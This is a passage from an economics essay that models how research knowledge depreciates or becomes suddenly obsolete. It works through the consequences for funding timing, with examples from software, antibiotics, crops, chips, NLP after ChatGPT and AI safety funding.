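A patient funder gains more from work that lasts for ever, even though it is added to a larger stock. At 5 or 10 per cent, the distant years matter too little for that, and the smaller stock matters more. (The figure of 0.0077a is slightly above the steady-state 0.0075a because the stock at year 20 is still a little below its ceiling.)

Benefits that flow every year also reverse the timing advice for a single deadline, where early work was worth less. With a constant stock, no discounting and a fixed end date, a unit added in the running example is worth 0.0053a if five years remain and 0.0095a if 20 years remain, because early work has more time to be useful. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds in a model of an AI company that safety spending should usually come early, since the danger accrues throughout the period and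 early knowledge reduces more of it. Depreciation weakens this argument but doesn't necessarily overturn it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models safety knowledge that loses value as AI systems become more capable. In the main scenario, losing half its value over the whole period delays the best start for a year-long safety pause by only two months.

### Interest plus depreciation

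The present value gives a rule for how much research to fund. Suppose that a unit of effort costs one dollar and that a is in dollars per year. It pays to keep adding effort until the next unit is worth exactly what it costs, which happens when

a/S = r + δ

The left side is the gross return. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen derive the same condition for a firm by setting one dollar of R&D equal to the present value of what it will earn. Similarly, a taxi owner needs the yearly takings from another car to cover the interest on its price and the wear. After depreciation, the net return is r, as for any other investment.

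In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, Jones and Williams (1997) offer another way to see why. They imagine moving one unit of output from consumption to research this year, then cutting research next year by just enough to return the stock of ideas to its old path. The rate of return is the net gain in consumption. If the stock depreciates, only 1 − δ of the extra unit is left next year, so research can fall by only that much. Adding the year's benefit, a/S, and subtracting the original unit gives a net return of a/S − δ.

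Under this condition, a funder whose field depreciates faster should maintain a smaller stock but spend more each year. The best stock is a/(r + δ), and maintaining it takes yearly spending of aδ/(r + δ). If a is $10 million a year and r is 5 per cent, raising δ from 5 to 15 per cent lowers the best stock from $100 million to $50 million but raises yearly spending from $5 million to $7.5 million.

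Economists found the same pattern in advertising. *The Effects of Advertising on Intraindustry Shifts in Demand* (Grabowski, 1977) uses a model by Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow in which advertising builds a stock of goodwill that depreciates at a constant rate δ. The best level of goodwill, relative to sales, is proportional to 1/(r + δ). The advertising needed to keep goodwill steady at that level is therefore proportional to δ/(r + δ), as in research.

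Grabowski, though, says the best ratio of advertising to sales falls when depreciation rises. This is also correct, because he holds constant how strongly demand responds to this year's advertising, while the previous calculation held constant how strongly it responds to goodwill. When he applied the model to five American industries, the calculated ratios were close to the actual ones for cigarettes, soft drinks and cereals. This is some evidence that firms treat advertising as investment in a stock that wears out, although advertising may differ from research in many other ways.

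For research, the condition is harder to test. Hall points out that a higher δ raises the yearly cost of each dollar of R&D stock but also makes the true stock smaller. Suppose the firm that spends $40 million a year on R&D, with spending growing at 5 per cent, faces an interest rate of 5 per cent. At 15 per cent depreciation, its stock is $200 million and costs 20 per cent a year, or $40 million. At 5 per cent depreciation, its stock is $400 million and costs 10 per cent a year, also $40 million. Even an economist who knew this total exactly could not infer δ from it. In much of Hall's data, R&D growth is close to the interest rate, as in this example.

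Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen expect firms to aim for a normal return when choosing how much R&D to do, but the return firms earn may be well above or below it. A high measured return may therefore reflect luck as well as too little research.

Depreciation also reduces how much extra research a high return justifies. Jones and Williams compare a social return of 30 per cent with a 7 per cent return on ordinary capital and conclude that the best level of R&D spending is at least four times the actual level. The estimates they start from assume that R&D capital does not depreciate. Under V = a log S with no depreciation, the return falls from 30 to 7 per cent when the stock is 4.3 times as large, which is close to their figure. If the depreciation rate δ is 15 per cent and the 30 per cent is a net return, the gross return has to fall from 45 to 22 per cent, and doubling the stock is enough. If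 the 30 per cent is a gross return, an increase of about a third is enough. Research still looks underfunded after allowing for depreciation, but by much less.

### When each year's effort has diminishing returns

So far, twice as many researchers have added twice as much to the stock in a year. In practice they may duplicate each other's work, or the extra people may be less able. Jones and Williams call this the "stepping on toes" effect and model it with an exponent on current research effort. The same change to the depreciating stock gives

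dS/dt = I^η − δS

where η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1 nothing changes. At η = 0.5, a field needs four times as many people to add twice as much in a year.

Nobody knows η with much confidence. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to R&D inputs. For AI safety research, Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) uses 0.3, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.1 to 0.6. At 0.3, doubling a year's spending would raise that year's additions by 23 per cent. The estimate was a guess by Cook, who says some of the model's parameters got only about five minutes' thought.

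One extra unit of effort now adds ηI^(η−1) to the stock at first, so its value at the deadline becomes

a η I^(η−1) e^(−δτ) / S(T)

If yearly effort is constant, the ratios in the crossover table stay the same, because the term I^η scales the surviving stock and the stock without depreciation equally. If effort grows at rate g, yearly additions grow only at ηg, so the field's stock is older and the crossover comes earlier. For a field growing at 5 per cent with δ at 0.15, an η of 0.3 moves the crossover from 9 to 16 years before the deadline.

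A permanent 10 per cent rise in effort now adds aη log 1.1. At η = 0.3 that is 0.029a, less than a third of the earlier figure, but it still doesn't depend on δ. In a field with yearly benefits, the value of a unit of effort also falls to η times its earlier level, so the best yearly spending is aηδ/(r + δ), which still rises with depreciation.

The case for concentrating effort just before a deadline changes more. In the running example, we again add 200 researcher-years between years 20 and 40, but now set η to 0.3.

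| When the extra people work | Gain with δ = 0.15 | Gain without depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people in the first year | 0.003a | 0.010a |
| 10 people every year | 0.027a | 0.014a |
| 200 people in the last year | 0.053a | 0.010a |

Spreading the work out is best when there is no depreciation, because crowding wastes effort. With depreciation, the late burst is still better, but by a factor of two rather than 2.7 as previously. A gradual build-up is better than either. A funder who controls all the effort in a field and wants the largest stock at the deadline from a fixed total should equalise the value of an extra unit across all years. That requires effort to grow at δ/(1 − η) a year, before counting any interest on unspent money. With δ at 0.15 and η at 0.3, this is 21 per cent a year. With no depreciation it is zero, so the same number of people should work every year.

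A low η doesn't always make extra research less valuable, because estimates of a depend on η too. Under steady growth, progress rises by aηg a year, so the historical record gives only the product aη. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses this problem for the standard equation of technical progress, in which a is 1/β. An estimate for the whole economy from 1930 to 2015 puts β at 3.1 if η is 1. If η is 3/4, the same growth record implies a β of about 2.3, which raises a from 0.32 to 0.43 but leaves aη at 0.32. In a field of constant size, an extra unit of effort just before the deadline is worth aηδ/I, so its value is the same under both estimates.

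A different rule for building the stock makes the value of extra effort depend even less on how much work survives. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen describe a version in which the logarithm of this year's stock is a weighted average of the logarithm of last year's stock and the logarithm of this year's research. If the weight on new research is δ, one more unit of effort τ years before the deadline is worth

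a δ (1 − δ)^τ / I

where I is the effort in the year of the addition. The stock itself has dropped out. In the running example, a unit added just before the deadline is worth 1.5 thousandths of a, close to the earlier 1.58, and a permanent 10 per cent rise in effort still eventually adds a log 1.1. The rule breaks down for a field that stops work, since one year with no research would reduce the entire stock to zero.

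## Whether the effort or the results depreciate

The formula V = a log S first removes the effort that has gone out of date and then takes the logarithm of what remains. In an alternative version, effort first produces results, with diminishing returns, and the results then go out of date. Either version could be called "logarithmic returns with depreciation", and without depreciation both reduce to V = a log C. With depreciation they give very different forecasts, including about whether early work does any good at all. Most of the comparison below is arithmetic from the two formulas, not published estimates.

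### Two orders of operation

Suppose that researchers solve the easiest problems first and that each doubling of all past effort brings the same benefit, as in the model of Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*. New results then arrive at a rate of aI/C a year. Let K be the value of the results still in use (and not, as in Hall's equations, a firm's R&D stock). If a share δ of them goes out of date each year,

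dK/dt = aI/C − δK

This is the depreciating-results model, and V = a log S is the depreciating-effort model.

When effort grows at a steady rate g, C tends to I/g, so new results arrive at a constant rate of ag per year. Losses grow with K until they match that rate, and K levels off at ag/δ. If effort grows at 5 per cent a year and δ is 0.15, K never exceeds a/3, however large the field becomes. In the depreciating-effort model, the same field gains 0.05a every year without limit.

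When effort is constant, C grows in proportion to time and new results arrive at a rate of a/t. That rate keeps falling, so K eventually falls toward zero, roughly as a/(δt). The table follows the running example from its start. To avoid an infinite rate of discovery on the first day, it adds 10 researcher-years to C and uses the same figure for S₀.

| Year | Depreciating results | Depreciating effort | No depreciation |
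|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48a | 3.23a | 3.43a |
| 10 | 1.53a | 3.97a | 4.62a |
| 20 | 0.67a | 4.16a | 5.30a |
| 40 | 0.22a | 4.21a | 5.99a |
| 100 | 0.07a | 4.21a | 6.91a |

With depreciating results, the field is at its best in its third year and declines from then on, although 100 people never stop working.

Solving the equation for K shows why. K equals a times the difference between log C today and a weighted average of log C in the past, with weights that fall by δ a year. It therefore measures the recent percentage growth in a field's cumulative effort. The field's size doesn't matter, so a field of 1,000 people and a field of 10 end up with the same K if both grow at the same rate. If the field in the running example grows from 100 to 110 researchers at year 20, the gain peaks at about 0.015a some nine years later and then fades, whereas in the depreciating-effort model it rises towards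 0.095a and stays there.

### What happens to the easy problems

The two models make different assumptions about a problem whose solution has gone out of date. In the invented field of forty problems, ten need 1 researcher-year each, ten need 10, ten need 100 and ten need 1,000. Suppose 15 per cent of the solutions become obsolete every year.

Suppose first that an obsolete solution reopens its problem, and that solving it again takes as much effort as before. Keeping the twenty easiest problems solved takes 15 per cent of 110, or 16.5 researcher-years a year. Keeping the thirty easiest solved takes 166.5. A staff of 100 can therefore keep the twenty easiest solved, plus about five or six of the next ten. A staff of 1,000 can keep ten more solved than that. Each tenfold increase in effort adds the same number of solved problems, so returns are logarithmic. In this depreciating-effort model,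 the effort embodied in the working solutions follows dS/dt = I − δS. The model depends on having enough researchers to re-solve the easy problems as they reopen, which takes little effort.

If the problems instead never reopen, the 100 researchers finish the thirty easiest in 11 years, and after that each new solution takes them ten years. A solution lasts 6.7 years on average, so most of the time the field has one working solution or none.

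A single stock therefore cannot always represent both how much of a field's past work is still useful and how many of its easy problems are gone. The depreciating-effort model uses S for both. The depreciating-results model lets usefulness decay but measures depletion by C, which never falls. A funder who learns that most of a field's old work is useless still doesn't know whether easy problems remain, because earlier researchers may have solved them even though the results are no longer useful.

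### Early work with a negative value

If easy problems stay used up, an extra researcher-year has a cost as well as a benefit. It brings a result now, but everyone who comes later faces slightly harder problems. For work done τ years before a deadline T, the value is

a e^(−δτ) / C(T − τ) − ∫ a I(s) e^(−δ(T−s)) / C(s)² ds

with the integral running from T − τ to T. The first term is the part of the new result that survives until the deadline. The integral is the later finds that the extra work displaces, each reduced by its own depreciation. With δ at zero, the two terms leave a/C(T), the usual answer.

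Depreciation reduces the first term more, because the extra result is older than any of the finds it displaces. Here is the value of an extra researcher-year at year 20 of the running example, in thousandths of *a*, with entries rounded separately.

| Years to deadline | Surviving result | Later finds lost | Net value | Value if effort depreciates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
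| 5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.07 |

The extra work has zero net value when the deadline is 12.7 years away. If the deadline is fixed at year 30, extra work is harmful until a little more than 12 years before it. In a field that has long grown at a steady rate g, extra work stops being harmful ln(δ/g)/(δ − g) years before the deadline. At δ = 0.15, that is 13 years for growth of 3 per cent, 11 years for 5 per cent and 5 years for 25 per cent.

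Taken literally, this means researchers should save the easy problems until shortly before anyone needs the answers. Even more strangely, the earlier table implies that a field of 100 people would have 2.48a at the deadline if it began three years before, but 0.67a if it began twenty years before.

There is good reason to distrust this negative value. Suppose early researchers solve an easy problem and the solution is useless by the deadline. If the problem still matters, their successors can solve it again, at worst with as much effort as it took the first time. They can always proceed as if the early work had never happened, so it cannot leave them worse off, and it will usually help, since rebuilding something from an old paper tends to be quicker than discovering it. Early work can have negative value only if nobody can recover the lost result with anything like the original effort, which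 is true only in special cases.

Even then, the result has to decay over time whether or not anyone uses it. If it decays only with use, people can make the discovery early and keep it in reserve.

### Software, drugs, crops and theorems

Software is the clearest case of problems that reopen. When a new operating system replaces an old one, programs written for the old one lose most of their value. The new system still needs a calendar and a text editor, and these are about as easy to write as before. The depreciating-effort model fits this well and may be too pessimistic, because programmers already know what a good text editor does. New methods can also bring quick gains in an old field. Erdil and colleagues describe one example, the 2020 jump in Stockfish's efficiency. A model in which discoveries become steadily scarcer as C grows would not predict such a jump.

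Antibiotics are closer to the depreciating-results model. Bacteria evolve resistance, so a drug can lose its value quickly. *Advances in Development of Antimicrobial Peptidomimetics as Potential Drugs* gives the example of linezolid. Researchers isolated a resistant strain of the bacterium MRSA only a year after the drug came to market. Resistance does not make new antibiotics easier to discover, however. According to *Current economic and regulatory challenges in developing antibiotics for Gram-negative bacteria*, companies brought out more than 20 new classes of antibiotic between the 1940s and 1960s, mostly by testing what soil bacteria produce. After decades, this method stopped yielding much, and only five new classes have reached the market since 2000.

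Falling effort explains part of the decline, though. *Sustainable solutions to the continuous threat of antimicrobial resistance* reports that American approvals of new antibiotics dropped from 16 in 1983–1987 to 3 in 2008–2012. It also cites a 2004 survey that found only six antibiotics in development at drug companies, compared with eight drugs for overactive bladder. After Congress added incentives in 2012, regulators approved 15 more antibiotics by the end of 2021. Most recent approvals were for drugs in known classes, so they are weak evidence that the easy problems have reopened, but they do suggest that aI/C does not explain all of the earlier decline.

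Early antibiotic research also probably didn't have negative value, even when judged by its value at a distant deadline. Resistance spreads because people use a drug, so a company that found one early and kept it for emergencies would have used up an easy discovery but still had a drug that worked. Antibiotics also brought benefits every year, so their value can't be measured at a single deadline.

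Crop research looks more like software. Pests evolve too, but breeders and agronomists put much of their effort into recovering lost gains. Sparger, Norton and colleagues found in *Is the share of agricultural maintenance research rising in the United States?* (2013) that 40 per cent of American agricultural research goes to maintenance, which protects earlier gains. So much maintenance would make little sense if lost gains could not be recovered. The figure doesn't show whether each round of repair takes more effort than the last. According to DTN's *An Urban's Rural View* (2026), the economists Philip Pardey and Vincent Smith warn that farm productivity may start to fall unless public research funding rises substantially and soon. Both models allow for such a decline. If effort depreciates, productivity falls when research drops below the replacement level, whereas if results depreciate,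 it eventually falls even at constant funding.

Maintenance also complicates the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. For crops, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* counts research on protection and maintenance as part of the input, but measures output as yield growth after any losses. It finds that research productivity falls by about 5 per cent a year. A rising maintenance share would cause such a fall even if new ideas were no harder to find, but not for long. If the share rose from zero to 40 per cent, measured productivity would drop by 40 per cent, which is about ten years of the observed decline. The yield series go back to the 1960s, so most of the decline must have another cause.

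Finally, a theorem hardly depreciates. When the depreciation rate δ is zero, the two models coincide and only depletion matters. Cotton-Barratt suggests the classification of finite simple groups, a project to list all the basic building blocks of a kind of algebraic structure, as a possible case in which the supply of open problems shrank as people worked. But a theorem can stop being useful while remaining true, for instance because a more general one has replaced it or because people no longer work on the subject it served. Its value then decays, and proving it again would not produce a new result. If the aim is new and useful theorems, the depreciating-results model applies. The loss is fairly harmless here, because the old theorem is still available to anyone who needs it.

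### What counts of discoveries can show

Rescher's evidence for logarithmic returns consists largely of counts of everything anyone has found, whether or not it still matters. If finds arrive at the rate aI/C, the total ever found is a log C plus a constant, however quickly the finds become worthless. Counts can therefore support the part of the depreciating-results model that describes discovery. They cannot show that K is growing or support V = a log S, because K and S are both net of losses.

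One way to correct a count of results is to subtract those that have fallen out of use. *A Comparative Assessment of Approvals and Discontinuations of Systemic Antibiotics* does this for medicines. American regulators approved 77 new systemic antibiotics between 1980 and 2021, and 32 of them (42 per cent) were no longer on the market by the end of that period. A count of approvals would therefore overstate the number still on the market by about 70 per cent. Among all other new drugs, 178 of 1,233 (14 per cent) had left the market. Discontinuation is an imperfect measure of obsolescence, because six of the 32 antibiotics left for safety reasons, others may have sold badly, and a drug can stay on the market long after resistance has made it much less useful.

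Measures of performance do better, because they record what people can do now. If a new chip design makes an old one obsolete, transistor density already reflects the change, so no further deduction for obsolescence is needed. The record for chips rules out the depreciating-results model with any large δ. Density grew by about 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, a total rise of about three-million-fold. If 35 per cent had been the rate of new finds, and 15 per cent of the accumulated gain in log density had vanished each year, the gain would have levelled off at 0.35/0.15, or 2.3 in natural logarithms, leaving chips only about ten times as dense as at the start.

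The depreciating-effort model passes this test for any δ, but so does a model without depreciation, because steady growth in effort hides depreciation.

### Depreciation in the Jones equation

Growth economists have their own way of adding depreciation. The standard equation for technical progress comes from the economist Charles Jones, who restates it in Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, without any loss of ideas. Eden and Kuruc (2023), in *Marginal Benefits of Population*, subtract a constant:

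(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ − δ_A

Here A is productivity, and δ_A is the percentage by which it would fall each year if research stopped. (Eden and Kuruc put population where I stands, on the assumption that a fixed share of people do research.)

With λ = 1, this turns out to be the depreciating-effort model under another name. Multiplying both sides by βA^β gives

d(A^β)/dt = βθI − βδ_A A^β

so A^β follows the same rule as the surviving stock S, with a depreciation rate of δ = βδ_A. It follows that log A equals (1/β) log S plus a constant, and a = 1/β. If λ is below 1, the same holds with I^λ as the yearly addition.

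The assumption that problems reopen is implicit in this equation. The term A^(−β) makes discovery harder as productivity rises, so discovery becomes easier again when productivity falls. Without depreciation, current knowledge is the same as everything ever discovered, so Jones had no need to choose which of them makes ideas harder to find, but the choice matters once knowledge can be lost. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* uses current knowledge, as Eden and Kuruc do, and its cycles depend on this choice because the stock could not rebound if the easy discoveries were gone for good.

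At constant effort, productivity settles where new ideas just offset the losses. Eden and Kuruc picture this as a world so full of knowledge that maintaining and organising it takes up all the research effort. They point to librarians, textbook authors and Wikipedia contributors as evidence that knowledge needs upkeep, and also mention the loss of Roman concrete and of important technologies in isolated hunter-gatherer societies. As with any permanent rise in effort, the eventual gain from a larger population doesn't depend on the depreciation rate, δ_A. A 1 per cent larger population eventually raises productivity by λ/β per cent.

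The conversion δ = βδ_A matters when someone takes a rate from one literature and uses it in another. Jones puts β at about 3 for the American economy if λ is 1. A 15 per cent depreciation of research effort would then mean that productivity fell by 5 per cent a year if research stopped. Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, considers much lower values of δ_A, 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, which correspond to δ of 0.3 and 0.9 per cent. Kuruc chose them because anything larger seemed too great a drag on growth, and says that the depreciation of knowledge is essentially unstudied at this level. Eden and Kuruc cite firms' high depreciation rates as support for including a depreciation term. Those rates are weak evidence of how large the term should be, since private depreciation is probably faster than social depreciation.

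Jones puts β for computer chips at about 0.2, so under the conversion a δ of 15 per cent would imply that chip density would fall by more than half in the first year without new research. This is absurd, because chipmakers would not forget that much in a year. Chip research becomes obsolete mainly because better research replaces it, so a constant δ is a poor guide to what would happen if the research stopped.

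It is also possible to keep the constant percentage loss but let the easy problems stay used up, by making discovery harder in line with everything ever found. For λ = 1, this gives

d(log A)/dt = aI/C − δ_A

Under steady growth in effort, progress is now ag − δ_A a year, so depreciation slows growth permanently. With a at 1/3, g at 5 per cent and δ_A at 0.3 per cent, progress is 1.4 per cent a year instead of 1.7. An extra researcher-year is worth a/C(T) whenever it takes place, and its value never turns negative, because the loss each year is the same whether or not anyone did the extra work. For early work to be harmful, as it can be in the depreciating-results model, depletion must therefore be permanent and the extra result itself must decay.

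Bitzer and Stephan (2002), in *A Schumpeter-inspired Approach to the Construction of R&D Capital Stocks*, object to constant depreciation. They note that a constant rate implies humanity would eventually return to the Stone Age if research stopped. They assume instead that old knowledge disappears only when new knowledge displaces it. Each year's research counts in full at first, and two years later it displaces old knowledge equal to a fraction θ of the amount it added (unrelated to the θ in the Jones equation). From data on manufacturing industries in 12 countries between 1975 and 1997, they estimate θ at 94 per cent, which would mean that only about 6 per cent of new knowledge adds to the stock permanently.

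Under this rule, the stock in the running example is about 310 researcher-years at year 20 and 433 at year 40. Progress over those twenty years is therefore 0.33a, compared with 0.05a under constant depreciation and 0.69a with no depreciation. If everybody left at year 20, the stock would drop to about 123 within two years and then stay there. The 94 per cent figure is uncertain. Bitzer and Stephan report that their later results hardly change when they set θ to 80, 90 or 95 per cent, so their data give little basis for choosing among these values. At 80 per cent, 20 per cent of new knowledge would last, rather than 6 per cent.

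## Gradual decay and sudden obsolescence

A constant depreciation rate describes a field well if its results go out of date one at a time, for unrelated reasons. Suppose a field has 1,000 results and each has a 14 per cent chance of becoming useless this year. If those chances are independent, the field will lose about 140 results, and almost certainly between 105 and 175. If all 1,000 results instead depend on the same method, the average loss is still 140, but the field has an 86 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 14 per cent chance of losing everything.

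Something close to sudden obsolescence happened in natural language processing, the study of how computers can handle human language, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers in the field. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that many of the problems people were working on disappeared in a day. Thomas McCoy of Yale said that a single project quite often loses out to somebody else's, but that ChatGPT did this to entire types of research. These accounts rely on memory rather than measurement, and not everyone agreed. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen didn't think anyone had solved the problem of language.

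### A shock that wipes out the stock

Let h now be the yearly rate at which shocks arrive, so the chance of τ years without a shock is e^(−hτ). Each shock reduces the stock to zero, and nothing depreciates between shocks. If researchers continue at the same pace after a shock, the stock is all the work they have done since the last shock. The results below are calculations from these assumptions, not published estimates.

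On average across possible outcomes, the stock grows by I − hS a year, which is the perpetual inventory rule with h in place of δ. With h at 0.15, the average stock in the running example is 633 at year 20 and approaches 667, the same as under gradual decay.

The stock at any one time may be far from this average. *Unidirectional Random Growth with Resetting* (Biró and Néda, 2017) studies quantities that grow steadily and sometimes drop back to zero, and applies the model to citations, incomes and city sizes. If growth and the chance of a reset are both constant, the quantity eventually follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are the most common. In the running example, the median stock would then be 462, with a 14 per cent chance that the stock is below 100, which is one year's work.

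Average progress is therefore lower than the average stock suggests. In the long run it is

a log(I/h) − 0.577a

whereas gradual decay at the same rate gives a log(I/h). The number 0.577 is Euler's constant. It appears here because the logarithm of an exponentially distributed quantity with a mean of 1 averages −0.577.

The gap arises because a logarithm falls further for a loss than it rises for a gain of the same size. Suppose one field always has a stock of 400, while another has 100 half the time and 700 the other half. Compared with a stock of 400, a stock of 700 raises progress by 0.56a and a stock of 100 lowers it by 1.39a, so the second field averages 0.41a less progress than the first.

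In the running example, total shocks reduce progress by as much as a permanent 44 per cent cut in effort. The long-run gap is the same for any h, because rarer shocks let the field build a bigger stock, so each shock destroys more. For a field that starts from nothing, the gap takes time to develop, and in the running example it is 0.54a at year 20. If we measure progress as a log(1 + S/S₀), with S₀ at 10 researcher-years, so that it cannot fall below zero, the long-run gap is 0.52a.

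Growing fields lose less, because they replace lost work sooner. To calculate the loss, we can use a general rule for processes that restart at random, which *Brownian gyrator model with stochastic resetting* (2026) applies to a problem in physics. The long-run distribution is an average over the time since the last restart, with each length of time weighted by its probability. If effort grows at rate g and h/g is a whole number n, the gap is

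a (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n − log(1 + n))

If h is 0.15 and effort grows at 5 per cent a year, n is 3 and the gap is 0.45a. If effort grows at 25 per cent a year, a more general version of the formula applies and the gap is 0.23a.

These figures assume that people keep working after a shock. Biró and Néda also consider growth that speeds up as the quantity gets larger, which would fit a field whose past results attract money and students. Suppose yearly effort is 10 researchers plus 10 per cent of the surviving stock. The average stock is 200 under either gradual decay at 15 per cent or total shocks at the same rate, but the gap in average progress is now 1.31a because a shock leaves only 10 researchers to rebuild the field.

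### Work done before a shock

Under gradual decay, an extra researcher-year loses value as it ages, but it also gains something because the older stock shrinks. A total shock removes this gain. If a shock comes before the deadline, the extra work is worthless, and if no shock comes, all the older work is still there too. An extra unit τ years before the deadline is therefore worth

a e^(−hτ) / (S + Iτ)

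where S is the stock today.

Suppose the running example has its average stock of 633 at year 20 and the deadline is ten years away. Under sudden obsolescence, there is a 22 per cent chance that no shock comes, in which case the extra unit is part of a stock of 633 + 1,000 = 1,633. Its expected value is 1.4 ten-thousandths of *a*. Under gradual decay, 22 per cent of the unit is certain to survive, in a stock of only 659, so it is worth 3.4 ten-thousandths of *a*.

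The difference grows with the distance to the deadline. Values are again in ten-thousandths of *a*.

| Years to deadline | Gradual decay | Total shocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

If the field has never had a shock, its stock today is 2,000, and an extra unit of work done ten years before the deadline is worth only 0.00007. A funder could get this figure by discounting the new work for obsolescence and then dividing by all the work the field will ever have done. That method is correct under total shocks but wrong under gradual decay.

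### Money and people that can move

Shocks make early work less valuable, but they don't reduce the overall value of extra effort. If a field permanently raises its effort by 10 per cent, its stock will be 10 per cent higher from the next shock onwards than it would otherwise have been. The eventual gain is 0.095a, as under gradual decay. Work done after a shock is worth more because the field's stock is then small, and this offsets the value that early work loses.

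Suppose a donor can pay for one researcher-year now, ten years before the deadline, or wait and pay for it one year before the deadline. Under gradual decay, waiting raises the researcher-year's value from 3.4 to 13.1 ten-thousandths of *a*. Under total shocks, waiting raises it from 1.4 to 21.8 ten-thousandths.

If no shock comes, late and early work are worth the same, and this possibility contributes 1.4 to both figures. The other 20.5 in the figure for late work comes from the chance that a shock hits during the first nine years. For example, after a shock five years before the deadline, the field finishes with a stock of 500, and one more unit is worth 20 ten-thousandths. A shock in the last year destroys the late work as well.

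The same reasoning applies to people. If an extra researcher works for all ten years and can move to the new approach after a shock, their work is worth 0.0091a, slightly more than the 0.0079a it would be worth under gradual decay. If they can only work on the old approach, it is worth 0.0014a.

Many language researchers did move to new work, though with difficulty. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, told Quanta Magazine that students who had started their dissertations often had to change direction sharply, but that nobody he knew quit. Beltagy's institute began building language models from scratch, which took more money than most academic groups have. Julie Kallini, who started a doctorate at Stanford in 2023, made sure to learn the fundamentals of machine learning and thought it unwise to specialise only in trends that might not last.

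In their model of AI safety funding, Cook and Corlouer assume that unspent money earns interest, while research loses relevance as paradigms change, at a guessed rate of 3 per cent a year. In one version, funders get six months' warning that general AI is about to arrive and can spend a tenth of their money in that time. This raises the model's measure of success by 36 per cent. However, the model spreads the effect of paradigm changes evenly over time, so it probably undervalues money held in reserve if those changes come as shocks.

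This argument for waiting has limits. If many donors hold money back for the same emergency, the stock after a shock will be larger, so each donor's contribution will be worth less. Other resources may also lose value before anyone uses them. Cook and Corlouer guess that influence over AI developers loses about a quarter of its value each year, much faster than research does.

### Partial shocks

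Some earlier work usually remains useful even after a large change in methods. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues compare the arrival of ChatGPT with an earlier era of large language models, which began in 2005 with machine translation. They identify lessons from that era that still hold and problems on which researchers outside the largest projects can still make progress. McCoy thought that language models had made some old philosophical debates in linguistics testable, which could make earlier work on those debates more useful.

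We can represent this by letting each shock destroy only part of the stock. The average loss is 15 per cent a year throughout the table, so milder shocks are more frequent. The last column gives the value of an extra unit ten years before the deadline, in ten-thousandths of *a*, for a field with a stock of 633.

| Share destroyed by each shock | Average time between shocks | Average progress lost | Value of an extra unit |
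|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7 years | 0.58a | 1.4 |
| 90% | 6 years | 0.40a | 1.9 |
| 50% | 3.3 years | 0.16a | 2.8 |
| Gradual decay | – | 0 | 3.4 |

If a shock destroys half the stock, half of the extra unit survives in a stock that is also smaller, so the unit still yields part of the gain it would have yielded under gradual decay. Even if only 10 per cent of the stock survives, it helps noticeably, because on a logarithmic scale 10 per cent is far better than nothing.

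A field can also have both kinds of loss. If it loses 5 per cent a year gradually and total shocks arrive at a rate of 0.10 a year, an average of 22 per cent of the extra unit survives after ten years. If no shock comes, the stock at the deadline is 1,171, so the unit is worth 1.9 ten-thousandths.

### Several paradigms at once

A field can protect itself by dividing its effort among approaches that are unlikely to fail together. Suppose it divides its researchers equally, each approach independently suffers total shocks at a rate of 0.15, and the surviving work on all of them adds up to a single stock. The average stock doesn't change, but the long-run gap in average progress shrinks.

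| Number of approaches | Average progress lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58a |
| 2 | 0.27a |
| 3 | 0.18a |
| 5 | 0.10a |
| 10 | 0.05a |

Adding just a second approach removes more than half of the loss. It also raises the value of an extra unit ten years before the deadline from 1.4 to 2.1 ten-thousandths of *a*, because one approach can now survive when the other fails. As the number of approaches grows, this value tends to 3.4 ten-thousandths of *a*, the same as under gradual decay.

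Approaches that look different may still become obsolete together. When Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access to GPT-3, he tried it on the topics of his recent students' dissertations. He thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in about a month. One model threatened many separate projects at once. A funder who wants protection against this should therefore ask which methods and assumptions projects share, since a variety of topics may offer very little protection.

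The calculation also assumes that all surviving work is useful at the deadline. Suppose that only one of two approaches will be in use then, and work on the other will be worthless. If the chances are 70 and 30 per cent, the best split of a fixed stock is also 70 to 30. With that split, an extra unit has the same expected value in either approach, because 0.7/0.7 equals 0.3/0.3. On average, it yields 0.61a less than knowing the right approach in advance and putting the whole stock into it. An equal split yields 0.69a less, and putting 95 per cent into the more likely approach yields 0.93a less.

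### When new research causes the loss

In all these calculations, losses arrive at the same rate whatever the field's own researchers do. Under the displacement rule of Bitzer and Stephan, they depend on new research. Bitzer (2005), in *Measuring Knowledge Stocks*, published in the journal *Kyklos*, takes the same approach, which comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea of creative destruction. As an equation for the stock W, the rule is

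W = all past research − θ × research at least two years old

where θ, the displaced fraction, is again 94 per cent.

The depreciation rule changes how the value of work depends on its age. In the running example, under creative destruction, an extra unit at year 20 is worth 1.6 ten-thousandths of *a* if the deadline is ten years away and 1.4 if it is twenty years away. Under gradual decay, the value falls from 3.4 to 0.7 between the same two deadlines. The value falls less under creative destruction because a unit keeps nearly all its remaining value once it has displaced earlier work. A unit added within two years of the deadline has not yet displaced anything and is worth about 27 ten-thousandths.

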